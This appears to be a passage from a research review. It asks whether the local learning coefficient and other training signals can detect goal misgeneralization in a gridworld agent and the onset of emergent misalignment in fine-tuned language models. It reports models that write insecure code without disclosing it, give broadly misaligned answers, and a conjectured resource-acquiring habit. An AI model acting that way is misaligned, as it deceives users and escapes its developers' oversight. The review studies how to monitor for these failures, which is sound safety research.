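The grid has 121 open cells surrounded by a wall. It is a simplified version of an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Corner episodes made up about a third of episodes in the January version's main setting and 40% in the November version's, although a caption in the November version still gives a third.

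The agent is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed them. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

Training usually passed through three policies. The table gives the average LLC estimates from 23 January runs, with standard deviations.

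| Policy | Behaviour | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the situation | 31 ± 3 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on one | 107 ± 16 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 562 ± 40 |

The first policy ignores what the mouse observes. It eventually reaches the corner, but it wastes moves by pushing against the walls. From a cell on the top row, 10 cells from the corner, it needs 20 moves on average. The second policy needs 10 moves from the same cell, and it also collects any cheese above the mouse, to its left, or both, which covers 29% of random placements by a count of the possible positions. The third policy finds the cheese wherever it is.

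Each time the policy changed, the regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly, a pattern the study calls "opposing staircases". In the November version, 23 of 25 runs with the same settings went through all three policies. During the second and third policies, the LLC tended to drift down while behaviour hardly changed. The January version attributes this to the network learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights rose smoothly in every run, so weight growth alone does not explain the steps in the LLC.

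### Runs that departed from the pattern

The sequence depends on the settings. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent never learns to look for it elsewhere. If it is always in a random cell, training does not favour the corner, so the first two policies do not appear.

Between these extremes, the January version tested two mixtures of episodes and four discount factors, with about 25 runs for each combination. When the cheese was in a random cell in 68% of episodes and the discount factor was 0.99, some runs went directly from the first policy to the third. When that share was 47%, with the same discount factor, some runs never reached the third policy in five billion moves. Occasionally an agent learned a partial version of the third policy that was optimal only when the cheese was on one side of the mouse.

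In the November version, a simple equation predicted when the agent would move from the first policy to the second:

gradient steps ≈ −180 + 688 · (share of random placements) + 15.1 / (1 − discount factor)

The equation's largest error was about 9%. With 60% random placements, it predicts 736 steps at a discount factor of 0.97 and 1,743 at 0.99. This increase makes sense, since wasted moves reduce the return only slightly when the discount factor is near 1. More random placements delayed the change, although the January version had argued that they would increase the incentive to abandon the first policy. The equation is a fit to the data and was not predicted from the free energy formula.

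Elliott and colleagues also had to define the policies, specifying which moves each one allows in every situation. They assigned a checkpoint to a policy if the agent's behaviour was close enough to it. The stage names therefore depend on human definitions, although measuring the LLC requires no labels.

### Whether the LLC adds anything to the regret curve

In Pythia-1B, samples far from the checkpoint had made an LLC curve closely resemble an upside-down loss curve. Elliott and colleagues checked whether their LLC simply mirrored regret by comparing the LLC's change per unit change in regret across the two transitions. The ratios differed significantly over 23 runs, so the relation is not linear. The LLC could still be a nonlinear function of regret, in which case it would carry no extra information. Its downward drift while regret stays nearly constant is better evidence that it carries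 extra information.

The sampler may nevertheless have moved far from the trained agent. Regret has an upper limit, and according to the paper, a sampler that moves too far will mostly find policies no better than a generic one. The November version used nβ = 1,000. If the January estimates used the same value, an LLC of 562 means that the sampled policies' average regret was at least 0.56 above the trained agent's. The corner-seeking policy's regret cannot exceed 0.48 in that setting, because it fails in only 71% of the random placements and no episode is worth more than 1. The policies sampled to describe the surroundings of the cheese-seeking agent would then have performed worse, on average, than the corner-seeking agent.

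The LLC is also defined at a local minimum, and the first two policies are probably not minima. If the cheese is immediately to the right of a mouse that always moves left, even a small chance of moving right would raise the return, though the network may be slow to find this improvement. Levine raises the same difficulty for deep linear networks. Their plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions, so the low-loss volume does not shrink to zero and the usual definition fails. One of Levine's open problems is to find the right replacement and prove that it rises as the loss falls.

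### Does the posterior explain the wait?

Elliott and colleagues contrast two explanations for an agent that has not reached the best policy. On what they call the standard view, the optimiser is imperfect or needs more compute. On their view, the posterior may prefer a simpler policy at the current amount of data, even though that policy has higher regret. The simpler policy wins when

difference in LLC > (n / log n) · difference in regret

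The January results allow a rough check. Random placements made up 68% of episodes, and the corner-seeking policy misses 71% of them. An optimal agent would earn at least 0.62 in each missed episode, so the difference in regret is at least 0.30. With an LLC difference of about 455, the crossing comes at no more than about 15,000 episodes.

Training collected 9,600 episodes in parallel for each gradient step, so the posterior should have shifted away from the corner policy within two steps. In one plotted run, however, the agent was still heading for the corner at step 2,000, after roughly 19 million episodes. Even if the LLC difference were ten times as large, the predicted crossing would come before 200,000 episodes.

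Rewards have no natural unit, so rescaling them could move the crossing. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles the difference in regret without changing the LLCs. But choosing the scale to match the observed delay would mean giving up the prediction about timing. So although the order of the policies supports the theory, the long stay at the corner-seeking policy looks more like slow optimisation than a preference for simplicity at that amount of data.

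The inequality is more informative when the cases that distinguish two policies are rare. Suppose the cheese were outside the corner in only one episode in 200, and the LLC difference of 455 were accurate. After a million episodes, the corner-seeking policy's extra regret would add at most about 3,500 to its free energy, while the cheese-seeking policy's extra complexity would add about 6,300. The posterior would still favour the corner-seeking agent, even though the cheese was elsewhere in about 5,000 episodes.

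Levine poses a related open problem about a one-dimensional version of the coin game, in which the coin is at the right-hand end in all but a small fraction of episodes. The problem is to calculate how often a network that learns by imitating good play will just move right. The answer for linear policies depends on how the situation is encoded as numbers, and nobody knows the answer for networks with as few as two hidden neurons.

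### Measuring only where the two agents look alike

The closest test of whether the LLC can detect a change of disposition uses the same trained agents but estimates the LLC only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. The second and third policies both have zero regret in those episodes, so they score the same.

| Policy | Estimated LLC, all placements | Estimated LLC, cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|
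| 1 | 31 ± 3 | 45 ± 6 |
| 2 | 107 ± 16 | 103 ± 34 |
| 3 | 562 ± 40 | 246 ± 149 |

On average, the LLC more than doubled between the second and third policies, even though the agent performed equally well on these episodes. One would expect this increase if the third policy locates the cheese even when it is in its usual place, since that takes more precisely set parameters than heading for a fixed corner.

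Individual estimates are much less useful. One standard deviation below the third policy's average is 97, which is lower than the second policy's average, so a single estimate often could not distinguish the two agents. Following one agent through training works better, because its curve often shows a spike or sudden change of slope at the transition.

Elliott and colleagues became more cautious about this result. In the January conclusion, they presented it as evidence that the geometry reveals structure "invisible to behavioral metrics alone". They left this claim out of the November conclusion. In an appendix, they report that the transition is "frequently visible", note the high variance, and suggest that better sampler settings might help.

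The January wording was too strong, because moving the cheese is also a behavioural test and reveals the difference immediately. A researcher who had not thought of that test could have detected the difference from the corner-only LLC, but not before the behaviour changed. The paper describes the LLC as rising during the transitions, when the agent was already behaving differently with the cheese elsewhere. Finding out whether the LLC ever rises first would require closely spaced checkpoints around each transition.

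### A changed policy and a known goal

A researcher with just the corner-only curve would know that something in the agent had become more complex, but not what. The same rise could accompany a policy that finds the cheese everywhere, one that finds it on only one side of the mouse, or a more elaborate way of reaching the corner. Elliott and colleagues knew which had happened because they could calculate the agent's action in every possible situation and draw it as arrows on the grid.

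Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not show what goal it is pursuing. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies when an observer knows what the agent is scored on. If the agent keeps performing well when the observer intervenes on its environment, the observer can recover a causal model of that environment from its choices. Recovering the goal and the model together is harder, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour. A mouse that goes to the corner might be pursuing the corner itself, or it might be pursuing cheese that it wrongly believes is always there.

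This ambiguity matters in practice because an agent with a faulty map might improve if it received better information, while one that pursues the corner would not. The LLC cannot show which description is right. Interventions could help, such as changing the part of the network that represents the cheese's position and checking whether the agent changes direction.

Elliott and colleagues extend their argument about simplicity to a more serious case, suggesting that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them because one general habit could be simpler than a separate strategy for each. Training could then favour the habit even if it earned slightly less reward. This remains a conjecture because the gridworld contains no such choice. Supporting it would also require evidence that the habit has a lower LLC, since a habit that is easy to describe in words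 may not have one.

### From the grid to language models

Elliott and colleagues propose reinforcement learning of language models as future work. Some of the theory might transfer well. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the text changes only when the model adds to it, so the condition about luck can hold if an automatic checker scores the answer. The condition is more likely to fail for an agent that browses live websites, where the same action can have different results.

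Regret itself is harder to measure, because nobody knows the best return a language model could achieve. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a study of how to choose training problems for language models, estimates it from repeated attempts. If the model solves a problem at least once, the estimate is 1 minus its success rate, so two successes in eight attempts give 0.75. If the model never succeeds, the estimate is zero, the same as for a problem it always solves. That is reasonable for choosing problems the model can learn from now, but it would miss the regret of a model that fails because it has not yet found a better policy.

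The LLC estimate avoids this difficulty because it depends only on how much worse the sampled policies are than the current one, so the unknown best return cancels out. Compute is a greater obstacle. Each gridworld estimate used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 starting positions per step, or 144 million episodes in all. This took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, more than the three hours needed for a whole training run. For a language model, each episode would require generating a full answer.

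The starting point also differs. The mouse began with random behaviour and learned its first simple policy through reinforcement learning, whereas a language model already has a complex policy before its first reward because it has learned a great deal from text. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen one existing behaviour over another, and under the theory the LLC need not rise in that case. If the newly favoured behaviour has both lower regret and a lower LLC, the LLC would fall as the policy changed, as it does in grokking.

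## The onset of broad misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples. If those examples are bad in one narrow way, the model can begin to behave badly on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a harder test for geometric signals than the gridworld, where researchers could list every situation and policy. It is also closer to what developers would want to catch, because an undesirable disposition forms while they are training the model for something else.

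In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not cause this broader misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it.

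The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the researchers picked those eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### When the misaligned answers appear

Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 training steps. The probability of misaligned choices changed quickly at the start of training on both insecure and secure code. The runs diverged only after about 40 steps, when the probability kept rising in the insecure runs but levelled off or fell in the secure ones. A detector that responded to any fast early change would therefore have raised a false alarm on the secure runs.

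The models' coding started to differ before step 40 and kept changing afterwards. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early would probably not separate the narrow skill from the broad misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein disagree. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. The table gives the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly in alignment.

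| Model and run | Last safe step | Share of the coding task already learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |

Schreiber and Goldstein say that misalignment emerges late. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it appeared a fifth of the way through training, which was late only relative to the coding task. The "safe" checkpoints could also have had a small amount of misalignment that was not statistically significant.

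Broad misalignment may have no sharp onset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased gradually as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, hoping that a model would learn the advice without becoming broadly misaligned. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

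### Gradient norms and a rotating adapter

Turner and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, which made up to 40% of a model's answers misaligned. To make the change easy to follow, they kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a very small addition to them, called a rank-1 adapter. It changes one weight matrix by

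ΔW = α · b · aᵀ

where a and b are learned vectors and α is a fixed scale. The adapter reads one direction, a, in a layer's input and writes to one direction, b, in its output. Everything the model learns from fine-tuning is therefore in two vectors.

They tracked two quantities. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the trained parameters. The second quantity measures how sharply the adapter's path bends. If v(t) is one of its vectors at step t, then

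c(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

Turner and colleagues reported a peak in the gradient norm and a sudden rotation of the adapter, and linked both to the onset of misaligned answers. The measure of rotation is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 for a complete reversal. Computing either quantity requires no labels beyond the training examples.

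Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce these signals in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They collected 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer. They trained the model on the harmful answers, then the safe ones, then the harmful ones again, for about 700 steps each. At a series of checkpoints, GPT-4o-mini scored 50 of the model's answers to each of eight harmless questions.

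The model became misaligned, but the signals did not reliably coincide with the change. The adapter's path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase. In later phases, it bent repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had no clear peak except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues considered spurious.

However, the study does not exactly repeat the original, because the published gradient norms come from a larger adapter spread across the whole model, not the rank-1 adapter. Rao and colleagues also compared the turn at step 200 in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from runs with the larger one. The original timing may therefore hold in the original set-up. The repeated turns in later phases are still a problem for using rotation as an alarm.

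Noise can also produce a c(t) near 0, as a real right-angled turn does, because two unrelated random movements in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Rao and colleagues ignored very small movements to reduce this effect.

Rao and colleagues also found that one of their behavioural results was false. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and a second round of harmful training barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, harmful training could make the model misaligned again.

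### Distances between output distributions

Another approach ignores the parameters and measures how much the model's answers change between checkpoints. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, borrowed it from physics, where researchers use it to locate changes of state without knowing in advance what to measure. In its simplest form, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints is

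D = ½ · Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the earlier and later checkpoints give to the text x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Researchers sample answers to a set of prompts, estimate D for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and look for peaks.

If a model answers a question with only "yes" or "no", D is about 0.02 when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and 0.64 when it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. D includes every change in the text, even changes that don't matter to a reader. For example, it reaches its maximum of 1 if the model always answered "Yes." before and always answers "Yes!" afterwards, although the meaning is the same.

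Arnold and colleagues found several peaks with trivial causes. When they prompted Pythia models with a bare number and varied it, the output changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021. Pythia's tokenizer uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two from 2021 onwards, which probably explains the jump. When they compared Pythia checkpoints from different points in training, short prompts gave peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These came from single checkpoints with unusual output, after which the model almost returned to its earlier behaviour. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side reduced their effect, but also makes the timing of a real change less precise.

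Arnold and Lörch applied the approach to emergent misalignment in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They first used the distance to locate the change without labels. A judge model then scored the answers for traits described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and they calculated how much of the total change each trait explained. They found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm would suggest.

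Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, and it worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The distance therefore mostly measured changes other than misalignment. A researcher who saw only the peak in distance would have known that the answers had changed, but could easily have looked for misalignment at the wrong time.

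### Harmless training that looks similar

A useful warning signal must not trigger when fine-tuning changes a model harmlessly. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested this more directly than the other studies in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared general measurements of change with a detector they designed to detect particular traits.

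The detector tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each trait had its own direction, which was the difference between the model's activations under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, the detector measured how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

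They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers, using runs on four datasets that GPT-4o had judged. They did the same for each general measurement. The test covered 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, and a checkpoint counted as misaligned if more than 6% of its answers were.

| Measurement | Misaligned checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
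| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The size of the change in activations seems to cause few false alarms, but the test made them easy to avoid. All the runs that stayed safe used one dataset of number sequences, which changed the activations relatively little.

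In a second, more demanding experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either dangerous or sensible answers to 1,000 questions about extreme sports. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, and the sensible ones to rates below 0.5%. Yet in the Llama and Qwen models, sensible training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far along the trait directions as dangerous training did, so it would be hard to tell these runs apart by distance alone. The seven-trait detector did better because it used the pattern of movement across the traits, and it flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

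The direction in which activations move is also not enough on its own to identify broad misalignment. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far.

The detector rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became misaligned, it flagged misalignment before the judged change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It also depended on being fitted to data from misaligned models. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful-advice and dangerous-sports runs from that data, it missed 68% of misaligned checkpoints.

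The signals differ in when somebody has to name the behaviour.

| Signal | Labels needed to compute it | When the behaviour gets a name |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm and adapter rotation | None beyond the training examples | Afterwards, when a judge model scores answers from the checkpoints |
| Distance between output distributions | None, but people choose the prompts | Afterwards, when a judge model scores traits that people have described |
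| Size of the change in activations or adapter weights | None | Beforehand, when judged runs determine what size counts as dangerous |
| Trait directions | People choose the traits and write the contrasting instructions | Beforehand, both in choosing the traits and in fitting the detector to judged runs |

### Curvature, susceptibilities and the missing LLC

None of these signals is the LLC. No published study appears to have tracked the LLC or a refined LLC in a language model through the onset of emergent misalignment, sycophancy, reward hacking or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger).

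*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) is the closest geometric work, but it studies a different failure, in which fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. It uses the Fisher information matrix to identify directions in the weights to which a model's safe behaviour is sensitive, and reports that a measure of geometric overlap predicts which fine-tuning tasks will damage that behaviour. Betley and colleagues distinguish this loss of refusals from emergent misalignment, because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse harmful requests.

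*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured the Fisher information on safety data after harmless fine-tuning. The curvature increased in the MLPs near the model's output, and the model refused far fewer harmful requests, while its accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. The geometric change accompanied real damage even though the training looked harmless, so inspecting the training data is not enough to tell whether such a change is a false alarm. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour. They also have to choose the safety data, so the measurement is only partly label-free.

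Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to study something closer to a practical disposition, the reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. But they measured a fully trained model, so their results cannot show when the bias formed. Their analysis also shows how easily a finding can be mislabelled. The weights they calculated for the training data seemed to penalise numbered lists, with a correlation of −0.075. The correlation was only −0.006 among 17,029 pairs of answers with nearly equal lengths, so the apparent response to formatting was mostly a response to length.

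Emergent misalignment would suit an LLC experiment in some ways. A rank-1 adapter has few parameters to sample, and a second run that trains the same model on harmless answers to the same questions provides a control. Researchers could estimate the adapter's refined LLC on neutral prompts at closely spaced checkpoints in both runs. If the LLC changed the same way in both runs, the change would not indicate misalignment.

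Betley and colleagues discuss evidence that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens features the model already has, including one that researchers call a "toxic persona". In Pythia-1B, components became more important to bracket matching while the number of directions that mattered grew little. If misalignment develops in the same way, a model's behaviour could change substantially while its LLC stays almost the same, so even a well-designed experiment might find little.
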